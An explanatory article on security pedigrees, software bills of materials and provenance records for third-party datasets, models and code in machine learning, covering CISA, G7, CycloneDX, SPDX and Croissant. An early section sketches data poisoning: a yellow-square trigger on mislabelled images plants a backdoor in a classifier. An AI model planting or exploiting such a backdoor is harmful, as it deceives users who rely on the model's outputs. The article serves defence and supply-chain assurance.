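# Security pedigrees and due-diligence records for third-party datasets and code in machine learning

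## What a security pedigree records and who relies on it

A security pedigree is a record of where a component of a software product came from, who has changed or handled it since, and what is known about its security. A due-diligence record is dated evidence of what a developer checked before releasing the product, who did the checking and how, what they found, and what the developer then decided. Both matter in machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, because developers make little of a product from scratch. They download data that others collected, install code that others wrote, and often start from a model that another organisation trained. Tampering or a mistake in any of these can end up in the finished product without the developer noticing.

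### One pipeline, from download to release

Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), a report from the US think tank Atlantic Council, uses the example of a model that decides whether a photograph contains a cat. Suppose a small company wants to sell such a model. Its pipeline is the chain of data, code, tools and machines that turns raw data into a tested, released model. A component is any item in the pipeline that an engineer can identify separately, and a third-party component is one that comes from an outside source.

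The company begins with a dataset, a body of data for training or testing a model. This one holds labelled photographs of cats, dogs, aeroplanes and coffee machines. The people who assembled it may have copied the photographs from websites and paid strangers to write the labels. Some image datasets contain only web links, so the company has to fetch the pictures from servers that the dataset's makers do not control. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) asks dataset makers whether their data relies on outside resources and whether anyone guarantees that those resources will stay the same.

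Next the engineers install packages of code to read the image files and do the arithmetic of training. Each package needs other packages, called dependencies, to run. The dependencies of those dependencies are called transitive dependencies. The engineers choose perhaps five packages by name and receive dozens, most of which they have never heard of. Many are open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that the provenance and integrity of many open-source projects are hard to discover. A component's provenance is where it came from and what people did to it before it arrived.

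To save money, the company downloads a general image model that another group has posted on a public hosting site, instead of training one from scratch. The model file holds weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. These weights depend on the other group's training data, which the company has probably never seen. An engineer then copies a short script from a public code repository to resize the photographs and remove duplicates. An automatic inventory may miss the script because nobody installed it as a package. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, still treats this kind of copied code as a dependency.

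The company trains its model on rented machines, using a ready-made bundle of operating system and tools from another organisation. It then tests the model on photographs the model has never seen, taken from a university's public repository. Sherman asks whether the university made the dataset or only hosts it, whether outsiders can upload whatever they like, and what controls decide who may add data. Tampered test data doesn't change the model, but it can hide a failure that untampered data would have exposed, so the test set needs a pedigree as much as the training set does.

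At release, the company packages the model with its own code and a software development kit, a set of tools customers use to build the model into their own programs. The company itself contributed some code, a set of training choices and the adjusted weights, and nearly everything else came from third parties. Sherman divides the data side of such a supply chain into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures (their designs), model weights, application programming interfaces (the channels through which programs exchange requests and results) and software development kits. A full set of pedigrees must also cover the code packages and build tools.

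### Two meanings of "library"

To a programmer, a library is a reusable package of code. The short glossary in Ecma International's *Terms and definitions*, part of the standard for the widely used inventory format CycloneDX, lists libraries in this sense as a type of software component, alongside frameworks, applications and operating systems. People who work with data also call a collection of images or texts a library. If a contract requires a supplier to list "all third-party libraries", the supplier may therefore list many code packages and no datasets, and both parties may believe it has complied.

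The safer terms are "code library" for a reusable software package that a pipeline installs and runs, and "training data library" for one or more datasets that a developer obtains from others. A malicious code library can do harm as soon as a machine runs it, for instance by stealing passwords, whereas a dataset usually does harm more slowly, through what the model learns from it.

### How tampering works and what hashes and signatures can prove

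Data poisoning is adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. In the cat example, an attacker might add photographs of dogs with a small yellow square in one corner and label them all "cat". The trained model could then do well on ordinary test pictures but still classify anything with a yellow square as a cat. The same attack is more serious when the model is used to control a door or screen medical images.

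Sherman finds that established security practices, such as encryption and limits on file access, already cover many risks to AI data, but he makes an exception for poisoning and backdoors. In the pipeline, an attacker doesn't need to break into the company, because the company downloads the poisoned photographs itself through its normal channels and then protects them like the rest of its data.

Hashes, digital signatures and attestations help people trace components. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows which key holder signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a signed statement about how, where or from what someone made a component, though Ecma International defines the term more loosely as any formal declaration that something is true. All three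 concern a component's identity and history. If a university's archive already contained poisoned pictures when the university computed its hash, a company's copy of the archive will still match. The match proves that the company has the file the university published, but somebody has to look at the data to find out whether it is safe to use.

### What goes into each record

Five questions separate the two records. The table pairs each with an invented entry for the cat company's test set.

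| Question | Where the answer belongs | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| What is this component? | Security pedigree | Household photographs, version 3, 40,000 files, with the hash of the archive |
| Where did it come from, and who has changed it? | Security pedigree | An outside volunteer uploaded it to the university repository; the company downloaded it on 3 March and removed 212 duplicates |
| Is it known to be unsafe? | Security pedigree | A search on 3 March found no public report of tampering |
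| What did we check? | Due-diligence record | On 10 March a named engineer compared 500 random pictures with their labels and found six errors, with no pattern |
| What did we decide? | Due-diligence record | The team lead accepted the dataset for testing and barred it from training |

A pedigree describes a component and can be passed on with it from one user to the next, while a due-diligence record is specific to one developer and one release. If fifty companies test their models on the same photographs, they can share most of a pedigree, but each needs its own evidence of what it checked because their products and tolerance for error differ. A bank and a maker of novelty phone apps might examine the same dataset, find the same six wrong labels and reasonably make opposite decisions about whether to use it.

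The answer to the third question is the easiest to misread, because "no known problem" means only that nobody had reported one, by the date of the search, in a place where the developer looked. For code, this is some evidence of safety, because the software industry regularly publishes security advisories, which identify a flawed component and the affected versions. Such notices are much less common for datasets. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes that dataset documentation should list known successful attacks on the data, which the usual template does not include. Until more dataset makers keep such lists, an empty entry is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

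Standards define "pedigree" differently, so anyone who meets the word in a contract or standard should check which meaning is intended. Ecma International uses it for data about a component's lineage or how the component was created or altered, and uses "provenance" for origin and chain of custody. In the NIST security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-4(4) Supply Chain Integrity*, pedigree is the activity of validating what a product contains and where it came from. A supplier with a well-kept file could meet Ecma's definition but fail NIST's if nobody had tested whether the file was true. The parent control, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance*, has organisations document and maintain provenance for the systems, components "and associated data" that they select, so an organisation using it can include datasets without waiting for a new standard.

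The amount of proof a pedigree needs depends on the level of assurance required. OWASP's *V6 Pedigree and Provenance*, a checklist from a software security non-profit, has three levels. At the lowest, a developer must know and document the provenance of modified components. The second level adds verifiable origin for all source code and binary components, and the third adds a chain of custody that an outsider could audit. Pedigrees also commonly have gaps. According to HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the CycloneDX format allows a developer to record a variant of a component even when its exact relation to the original is uncertain. This may be the accurate way to record a dataset that has passed through several anonymous hands.

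### Two roots: software security and dataset documentation

The practice of keeping these records has two origins, which for some years had little to do with each other. The better known is in software. By 2019, a working group at the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was studying how vendors could tell customers about the third-party components in their software, to help them make better security decisions (NTIA, *Framing Software Component Transparency*, 2019). In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity directed NIST to write guidance on, among other things, giving each purchaser a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. Another item, which myctrl.tools reproduces, concerned attesting "to the extent practicable" to the integrity and provenance of open-source software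 in a product. NTIA published the first minimum elements for an SBOM on 12 July 2021, and CISA and its partners replaced them in July 2026.

The usual comparison is with the ingredient label on food. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* makes this comparison and says one benefit of such a list is that federal departments can find and fix vulnerabilities sooner.

Dataset documentation began outside security, among researchers worried about how models harm people. Gebru and colleagues first circulated their proposal for dataset datasheets in March 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They were motivated by cases of unfairness. Commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many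 as 33 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Amazon cancelled a hiring system that had amplified gender bias. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with the model card, which describes a model's purpose, training, tests and limits.

The two lines of work diverged because they dealt with different kinds of fault. A software vulnerability is usually a particular flaw in particular versions of a component. Once someone has published it, a computer can check a company's list of components for the affected versions and flag any matches. This is why CISA wants SBOM data in a machine-processable form and regards manual review as unworkable at the scale of modern software. Whether a dataset is biased or fit for purpose depends on how it is used. A collection of studio portraits may suit a photo-editing tool and be useless for recognising faces in a crowd, so no central list of flaws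 could determine whether it is suitable. Gebru and colleagues therefore opposed automating the datasheet, because they wanted the people filling it in to stop and think.

"Datasheets for Datasets" does not propose datasheets for provenance or version tracking, or as proof of what a dataset contains. Even a well-written datasheet can therefore lack the two things a security engineer most needs: a way to confirm that she has the right file and a history of who altered it. Reviewing the field in 2025, Appel found that neither model cards nor datasheets had a dedicated security section yet. A model card has nine parts, including intended use and ethical considerations, and covers security only indirectly, mainly under risks and harms.

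Governments have since begun to combine the two. In June 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a concept for an "SBOM for AI" in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, which is available on the site of Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). Minimum elements followed in May 2026. In its 2026 guidance, CISA acknowledges that buyers of AI may want the information that engineers put in model cards or "data cards", but it adds no fields for it.

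### Who reads the records

The developer's own engineers read the records most often, usually in a hurry. When an advisory appears for an image-reading package, they want to know whether any of their products contains it, in which version, and whom to call. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without, though it gives no figures. With a dataset, the engineers also need to know which models they trained on it, because deleting the files does not remove what a model has already learned. People writing the records should not assume that readers have much background knowledge. Appel cites an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, including poisoning.

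Buyers want to know what they are bringing into their systems and whether the seller checked it before selling. NTIA's guidance for software customers describes suppliers providing an SBOM before purchase, on delivery or with later updates. The guidance left out software that runs on the supplier's machines and reaches the customer over the internet, which is how many companies sell access to models. CISA's 2026 minimum elements do cover it. A buyer also has reason to ask for some of the due-diligence record, since an SBOM lists components but doesn't show whether anyone checked them.

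A regulator looks for evidence that the developer has met a specific duty. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, makes an SBOM part of the technical documentation for products with digital elements. Facts serve this reader better than assurances. After taking legal advice, Gebru and colleagues stopped asking dataset makers directly whether they complied with regulations and instead asked factual questions whose answers would let others judge. They also had in mind readers with no official role, such as consumer advocates and the people whose data a dataset contains.

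Insurers and courts read the file when money or blame is at stake. Sherman mentions insurance companies as a source of ready-made checklists for supply-chain risk, which suggests they would check whether the developer applies a routine to every component or just has a few impressive documents about the components that happened to go well. An insurer would probably read the file twice, once to set a price and again after a claim to check whether the developer did what it had described in its application.

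A court would usually be the last to read the record, perhaps years after release, and would be examining one particular failure. It would mainly want to know what the developer knew on the day it shipped the product, and what a reasonably careful developer would have checked by then. Dates and names would matter a great deal, and a rough note from the week of the test would count for much more than a tidy account written after the accident. The same note can also be used against its author. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may expose its owner to legal risk, and a due-diligence record that shows a manager overruling an engineer's concern would do so more directly.

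## Listing the components in a bill of materials

A developer can keep a security pedigree only for the components it knows it has, so it starts with an inventory, usually a software bill of materials (SBOM). To make one, the developer chooses the boundary of the product, uses tools to generate a list of components from the build, adds any the tools missed, marks where the list is still incomplete, and signs the file. It issues a new SBOM with each release.

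### From the boundary to the signed file

The boundary determines which product the list describes. The cat company could draw it around the software development kit that customers install, the trained model, or the whole pipeline, including its photographs and rented machines. A list for the kit alone is short and easy to match against security advisories, but it omits the training data, which customers never receive even though it shaped the model. CISA accepts either one large SBOM or several linked ones, as long as the recipient can open them all. Three linked SBOMs would probably suit a small company, with one for the kit, one for the model and its datasets, and one for the training machines.

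Next the engineers run an inventory tool during the build, the process that turns source code into a program a machine can run. The tool can then read the exact version of each package as the machine installs it. If they run it on the source code beforehand, it may find only a request for "version 4 or later" of some package, and the build could then install any of a dozen versions. If they run it on the finished program, it has to recognise components from compiled files, some of which contain no component name. The engineers also need to run the tool separately for training, because the packages on the training machines may not be in the customer's kit.

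Inventory tools are good at finding packages installed by a package manager, the program that downloads and installs code. People have to add everything else, including the copied resizing script, the base model that someone downloaded through a browser, the datasets, and any outside service the product calls. They can find these components by checking download logs and storage folders, and by asking the engineers who did the work, preferably while they are still available.

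The company then marks any information it could not find or will not reveal, and signs the file. A signature doesn't make the list accurate, and CISA's minimum elements don't include checks for accuracy or completeness. The company keeps reissuing the file for as long as it releases new versions.

### The 17 fields and the rules for using them

CISA and its partner agencies set 17 data fields in July 2026, ten of them new since the 2021 version. Nine describe the SBOM itself:

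- **Author:** the organisation that ran the inventory tool, which may not be the one that made the product.
- **Author signature:** a digital signature that a recipient can trace to that organisation.
- **Timestamp:** the date and time of the latest change to the SBOM data.
- **SBOM version:** a number that separates a corrected list from the one it replaces.
- **Data format name** and **data format version:** what the recipient's software needs in order to read the file.
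- **Tool name** and **tool version:** the program that generated the list.
- **Generation context:** whether the author made the list before, during or after the build.

The other eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationship. The dependency relationship links a component to whatever needs it. An identifier is a string that a computer can look up in a database of flaws. One common identifier, the package URL, gives a component's source, name and version in one line.

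The "producer" field replaces the older "supplier name", which was ambiguous when one organisation made a component and another distributed it, as often happens with models. In an example from CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the entry for the language model Qwen-7B lists Alibaba Cloud as manufacturer and Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, as supplier. A customer with a security question about the weights would need to contact Alibaba Cloud.

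CISA's rules on practice matter as much as the fields. An SBOM should include every component, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 version asked only for the top level. CISA sets no minimum depth, but the list should be complete enough that when someone reports a flaw in a component it does not contain, the recipient can conclude that the product is unaffected. If the product contains the same component twice with different details, each copy gets its own entry. However, SBOM authors may leave out files that are not code, and CISA defines the hash field in terms of executable files, so the cat company could satisfy all 17 fields without listing any photographs.

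Every new version or update of a product needs its own SBOM. The author should also issue a revised SBOM after learning something new about a component or finding a mistake, even if the product has not changed. It makes sense to treat retraining a model as a new release, because the weights and perhaps the data are different even if the code is identical.

The rule on updates is stricter than it was in 2021, when the guidance explicitly allowed for mistakes because the practice was new. CISA now thinks the tools are good enough for recipients to expect accurate data. Authors should correct errors promptly, and recipients should accept the corrections but may still count the errors against the supplier when judging risk.

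CISA also wants the people who need SBOMs to get them promptly. A supplier may control who receives an SBOM but shouldn't stop an authorised customer from loading the data into trusted security tools.

### Why "unknown" and "withheld" need different words

A blank producer field can mean that the company could not find out who made the component, that it knows but has promised not to tell, or that the tool failed to fill the field in. The customer can't tell which, and the right response depends on the reason. If the company doesn't know the producer, asking again wastes time, and the customer has to investigate or accept a component that nobody can trace. If the company is withholding the name, one email may settle the matter.

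The 2021 guidance had a single category, "known unknowns", which organisations found ambiguous. CISA now has authors state whether they lack a piece of information or are withholding it. An author who redacts security information should give recipients a way to ask about it, and recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential component data is redacted. If nobody can identify a component's producer, CISA wants the entry to state that the component's provenance is unknown.

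The word "none" also needs care, because a package with no dependencies and a package whose dependencies nobody looked up will both show an empty list. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) lets authors mark a group of components or dependencies as complete, incomplete or unknown, with further values for lists that are incomplete only on the first-party or only on the third-party side. None of these values means "withheld", so an author who withholds information has to say so in a separate note or property.

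### The G7 elements for AI systems

CISA's fields cover little about models and data, which the G7 elements cover in more detail. France's ANSSI announced these elements on 13 May 2026 in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). It presents them as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a list, and expects the document to change as the technology does. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation, though national law may separately require some of the same information.

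There are 50 elements in seven groups, which the Working Group calls clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: CISA's nine fields, plus dependency relationships |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components, data flows, use of customers' data and area of application |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, hash, ancestry, training methods, limitations and licence |
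| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset used during the model's life |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's published security policy, and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

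Three of the ten dataset elements identify the dataset. The *name* is the one its creator gave it. The *identifier* refers only to that dataset and can be, for instance, its address in a repository. The *hash* lets others check that they have the same file.

Four more components describe the dataset and its contents. The *description* gives the dataset's purpose, such as pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or evaluation, and can also state whether it is public or private. *Content* covers the subject matter and file format. *Statistical properties* are figures such as the mean, range or skewness, where relevant. *Sensitivity* flags personal, copyrighted, medical, financial or national security data, or notes that the data is freely accessible.

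*Provenance* covers the creator, the sources, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how it was generated if it is synthetic. The *dependency relationship* lists the software used to create, change and maintain the dataset, and should also show when a dataset derives largely from another one. The tenth element is the *licence*.

The model cluster has separate elements for version, timestamp and hash algorithm, but the dataset cluster has none of them. Someone filling in a dataset entry should therefore put the version in the identifier and name the algorithm next to the hash, so that the recipient knows how to recompute it.

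The Working Group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help people estimate the damage from a compromise, but decided against it for now. It left file formats and tools to others. That work was still under way in 2026, when a public authority in Bonn invited bids for software to generate these elements automatically, according to Patterno's tender listing *Technical Implementation of an SBOM for AI (SBOM4AI)* (2026).

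### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent datasets and models

CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and wants recipients to accept either. Both can list datasets and models, but in different ways.

CycloneDX is an OWASP project, and its current Ecma standard, adopted in December 2025, covers version 1.7. The project has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected that December. Anyone starting an inventory now should check whether version 2.0 is out but need not wait for it, since the project promises that existing SBOMs will continue to work.

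In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", and its entry can contain a model card. Authors can describe the model's datasets briefly inside the card, which suits private data or a small part of a larger collection, or they can give each dataset its own entry of type "data" and point to it from the model. CycloneDX recommends a separate entry for most security and compliance purposes because it has room for the dataset's full provenance and pedigree. A separate entry also saves work when several models share a dataset.

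The format's "pedigree" field is narrower than a security pedigree in the sense used here. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* explains that the field records a component's ancestors, descendants and variants, as well as code changes and patches. Known flaws go in a different part of the file. In the project's example, a company's modified copy of a code library has the same name and version number (1.0.0) as the original but includes a fix for a published vulnerability. A search by name and version would flag the copy as vulnerable, and only the pedigree field shows that it has the fix. For a model, the ancestor is usually the base model that someone fine-tuned or compressed to make it.

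SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, divides its format into modules called profiles. Version 3.0.1 has nine, of which only the Core profile is mandatory, so a supplier that promises an SPDX document may not include any information about data. The AI profile covers a model's use, limitations, training methods and energy consumption. The Dataset profile covers a dataset's type, size and availability, and how it is collected, prepared and updated.

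A file that conforms to the Dataset profile must link every dataset to exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence, according to SPDX's *Dataset*. The declared licence is the one that came with the data, and the concluded licence is the one the SBOM's author believes applies after investigating. The two could easily differ for web-scraped photographs, because the person who assembled the collection may not own the pictures.

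The next version of SPDX is not ready for production use. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January for testing, warning that features might change, and the project's news page showed no final release as of 9 September. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to the AI and Dataset profiles and an increase from 59 to 76 in the types of relationship the format can express. The published international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962, dates from 2021, before the Dataset profile existed, and its replacement, *SPDX® Specification V3.0* (ISO/IEC, 2026), is a draft. A buyer who wants dataset information should therefore name SPDX 3.0.1 and the Dataset profile in the contract, not just the ISO number.

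### Two entries filled in

Here is how the cat company might use CISA's eight component fields to describe the package that reads its image files. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Example Image Reader |
| Producer | Example Imaging Project |
| Version | 4.2.1 |
| Identifiers | pkg:pypi/example-image-reader@4.2.1 |
| Hash value | 7d1e…c94b |
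| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Licence | **Unknown.** The package contains no licence file; the company asked the project on 4 March and has had no reply |
| Dependency relationship | The development kit includes this package; this package needs Example Array 2.0.3, which has its own entry |

The word "unknown" alone would satisfy CISA, but adding half a sentence about the failed search takes little effort and saves the customer from repeating it.

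The dataset entry uses the ten G7 elements. It describes the company's test photographs after an engineer removed the duplicates.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Household photographs, company copy |
| Description | Used only to test the model; the original is public |
| Content | 39,788 JPEG photographs of pets and household objects, with labels in a CSV file |
| Identifier | University repository, record 1182, version 3; company copy 3a |
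| Hash | SHA-256, 52ab…08fe, computed from the archive of the company copy |
| Provenance | A volunteer gathered the pictures from 60 households, labelled them by hand and uploaded them; the company downloaded them on 3 March and removed duplicates. Creator's name: **withheld** at the volunteer's request; the company's security contact takes questions |
| Statistical properties | 31 per cent of pictures have the label "cat"; median width 1,024 pixels |
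| Sensitivity | Freely accessible; 14 pictures show recognisable faces |
| Dependency relationship | Derived from version 3 of the original (SHA-256, e07c…4d13); the company removed duplicates with its own script, version 1.2 |
| Licence | CC0, with a link to the text |

The entry needs two hashes because removing even one picture changes the hash of the archive. A customer can compare the hash of the original with the university's copy. The hash of the company's version will match only the file the company used, so it can show which pictures went into the test but not where they came from. In CycloneDX, the pedigree field connects the two versions:

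```
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "household-photos-3a",
  "name": "Household photographs, company copy",
  "version": "3a",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "data",
        "name": "Household photographs",
        "version": "3"
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Removed 212 duplicate files on 3 March"
  },
  "properties": [
    {
      "name": "catcompany:dataset:creator",
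      "value": "withheld"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "properties" part holds any information that the format has no field for. The company chose the label "catcompany:dataset:creator", so customers will need an explanation of it before their software can interpret it. CycloneDX recommends registering the first part of such a label so that two organisations don't use the same label for different things.

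### How inventories go wrong

A bill of materials can have every field in place and still be wrong. In CycloneDX's own guide, the example of a medical model gives two datasets from different makers the same name, "UltraFeed-back dataset". Their identifiers are correct, so a person who compared them with the names would notice the mistake. The guide also lists a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72, which is impossible. Software that checks only a file's structure would accept both mistakes.

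Two inventory tools can produce different lists for the same product. One may read the packages that the engineers requested while the other examines the files on the machine, or one may include packages used only for testing. Sometimes only the spelling differs, as when "example-image-reader" in one list is "example_image_reader" in the other. The engineers can match most entries by identifier or hash and then check the rest by hand. Even when the tools agree, the list may be incomplete, because both may have missed the same copied script. The tool version field is also worth checking when the list changes suddenly between two releases. If the list grew by forty components in a week when nobody added code, the most likely explanation is an upgrade to the tool.

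If an SBOM omits copied code, a company can overlook a vulnerability in its own product. For example, an engineer might paste code from an image-resizing package into one of the company's scripts. When an advisory later reports a flaw in those lines, the company searches its SBOM for the package, finds nothing and wrongly tells customers that they are safe. CISA advises giving the copied code its own entry, named as if it were a local fork (a separately maintained copy). To find code that nobody remembers copying, CISA suggests comparing the product with public code repositories or running tools that analyse the finished program.

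Engineers often clean data or convert a model from one file format to another on their own laptops, and the automated build starts from the result. An inventory of the build therefore omits the tools they used. The omission shows up when somebody tries to recreate the file from its listed sources and gets a different hash. Running the inventory tool on the laptop and attaching the result to the release is also a mistake. The SBOM may then list versions that customers never received, and its hashes won't match the files in the product. A conversion run by hand belongs in the "formulation" section of CycloneDX, which records how someone made a component, step by step.

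**Data fetched at run time.** The kit might download a fresh list of cat breeds whenever it starts, and send difficult pictures over the internet to another company's model. Neither is in the build. The first symptom may be that the product's answers change although its version and all its hashes are the same. Network logs will confirm the cause if they show connections to addresses that are missing from the inventory. CycloneDX can list such connections as "services", with the address, the kind of data and its direction, and the G7 element for system data flow covers them too.

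The data returned by a listed service can change at any time. If the company wants to show later what its product received during testing, it has to save a dated copy of the responses and hash that copy. Image datasets that consist of web links have the same weakness. The pictures behind the links can change while the hash of the link file still matches, so the company should hash the pictures it downloaded.

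## Documenting where a dataset came from

To trace a dataset, an engineer starts with the copy on the company's machines and works back to the people, websites or programs that produced the data. The G7 elements have one provenance field for the result, which is enough for a summary, but the pedigree must record the whole chain.

### Working back from the copy in hand

Before anyone opens or cleans the files, the engineer records the download address, the date, the version label, the number of files and their hash. She then checks who runs the page the files came from. Popular datasets often circulate as re-hosts, copies posted by someone other than the makers, who may have converted the files, dropped some or left out the licence. She traces the copy back to the makers' own release, noting the account name and date of each re-host.

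The dataset's paper, code and documentation should give the original sources, the collection method and the dates. The reviewer lists every filtering, labelling and merging step in order, with the number of records before and after each one. If the count after one step differs from the count before the next, somebody changed the data without recording it.

This invented trace is for the photographs the cat company trains on.

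| Stage | What happened | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First source | A script copied photographs from a photo-sharing site, March to June 2022 | 48,000 |
| Merger | The makers added 20,000 pictures from an older university dataset; sources **unknown** | 68,000 |
| Filtering | They removed 6,400 pictures less than 300 pixels wide | 61,600 |
| Filtering | They removed 1,600 duplicates | 60,000 |
| Labelling | Three paid workers labelled each picture, and the majority label stood | 60,000 |
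| Release | Version 1.0, January 2023, under a CC BY 4.0 licence | 60,000 |
| Re-host | An unrelated account compressed the pictures and posted them without the licence, August 2024 | Not stated |
| Company's copy | An engineer downloaded the re-host on 5 March and hashed it | 59,988 |

Twelve pictures are missing, probably because the compression failed on them. More seriously, compression changed the hash of every remaining picture, so the company can't show that they are the makers' pictures. The simplest remedy is to delete this copy and download the makers' release. The company also needs to trace the university dataset separately or leave its sources marked as unknown in the entry.

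Engineers should also trace the licence at every stage of a dataset's history. A photo-sharing site may have stricter terms than the dataset's makers do. A licence file in a code repository may cover the code but not the data. Engineers should save dated copies of the licence and the site's terms, because either can change.

### Data that a model generated

For synthetic data, the pedigree has to identify the generating model and include the prompts, settings and date. It also has to give the model's exact version, because a company that sells online access to a model may update it without changing its name. The prompts should be complete, including any text or pictures that a script inserted, because that material has its own source and licence. Even then, the engineers may not be able to generate the same data again, so they should keep the output and hash it.

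A model used to generate data is also part of the dataset's pedigree, and its provider may restrict what customers do with the output. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of widely used text datasets and found that OpenAI's terms of use accounted for 12.3 per cent of them. Those terms forbade using the output to develop competing models. It is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloads the data from a third party, which is a good reason to record who generated the data and under which account.

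Real pictures with machine-written labels need both kinds of record.

### What the documentation schemes capture

Four schemes offer a standard form for this information. The datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed rely most on prose, with written answers about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and upkeep. Data cards, which researchers at Google proposed in 2022, are structured summaries for people deciding whether to use a dataset. Croissant is a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons. The fourth comes from the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that wanted common terms for data they buy and exchange.

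| Scheme | Captures | Leaves out | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Why and how people made the dataset | File hashes and version history | A set of questions, without numbered releases |
| Data cards | An overview of the dataset and its suitable uses | The origin of individual records and changes to them | A template that organisations adapt |
| Croissant | Files, structure and licence; optionally hashes and lineage | The makers' reasons, unless they add them | 1.1, January 2026 |
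| Data and Trust Alliance standards | Origin, method, rights and intended use of a whole dataset | The history of individual records | 1.0.0, July 2024; successor in draft |

Croissant is the most useful of the four for a security pedigree. *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the format, explains that it adds a layer of description on top of the data without changing the files. Version 1.1 can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source, the process that produced it and the person or program responsible. In one example from MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the metadata names no author for the images but gives the name and version of the program that wrote the labels.

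Most of this is optional, however. A valid Croissant file must have a name, description, licence, creator, publication date, web address and list of files. The dataset's version and file hashes are only recommended, so a valid file may not identify the copy someone used. For "live" datasets, which keep growing, MLCommons advises against giving a hash for any file that will still change. A developer who trains on a live dataset therefore has to save and hash a dated copy. Any hashes that are given are also worth checking. The specification's opening example has 32-digit hexadecimal values in fields labelled "sha256", but a SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits.

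Croissant has by far the largest measured uptake. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, and the Open Data Institute put the number on Hugging Face alone at over 800,000. The data sites Kaggle and OpenML also use it. But a hosting site can generate the description automatically from an existing data card, so these counts are weak evidence of how many datasets anyone has traced to their source. There is no comparable count for datasheets and data cards, and Longpre and colleagues thought datasheets were becoming rarer as datasets grew and copyright disputes made developers cautious.

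The Data and Trust Alliance's standards have a smaller, more corporate following. Nineteen of its members, including Pfizer and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how the company uses them in its process for clearing new data. The standards body OASIS Open then took over the work. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents a first draft of the successor, dated 7 May, and asks for comments by 12 June. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) shows that a separate international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC 5181, had reached its final draft by July.

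A small developer could reasonably use Croissant to describe the files and lineage, and add a page of datasheet answers on how and why the makers collected the data. The Alliance's terms are more useful for buying data from a large company that already uses them.

### How often the records are missing or wrong

The best-known measurements come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts. In their 2023 audit, Longpre and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning language models, drawn from 44 popular collections. For each dataset, they gathered every licence listed on GitHub, on Hugging Face, on the research index Papers with Code and in the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself. If several applied, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

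The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. After the manual search, only about 30 per cent still had none, so in many cases the information existed but had not reached the hosting site. The sites also showed terms that were too permissive for 29 per cent of the datasets on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. These rates include datasets with no listed licence, such as 217 of the 505 on Hugging Face, whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use. The auditors thought people often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

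The group's second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), found no licence or statement of intended use for 19 per cent of text datasets, 14 per cent of speech datasets and 36 per cent of video datasets. It covered different datasets and combined documentation from several sites, so the lower figures are not evidence of improvement. It also found that 79 per cent of the text data, by volume, had a permissive or missing licence even though the terms of some of its original sources barred commercial use.

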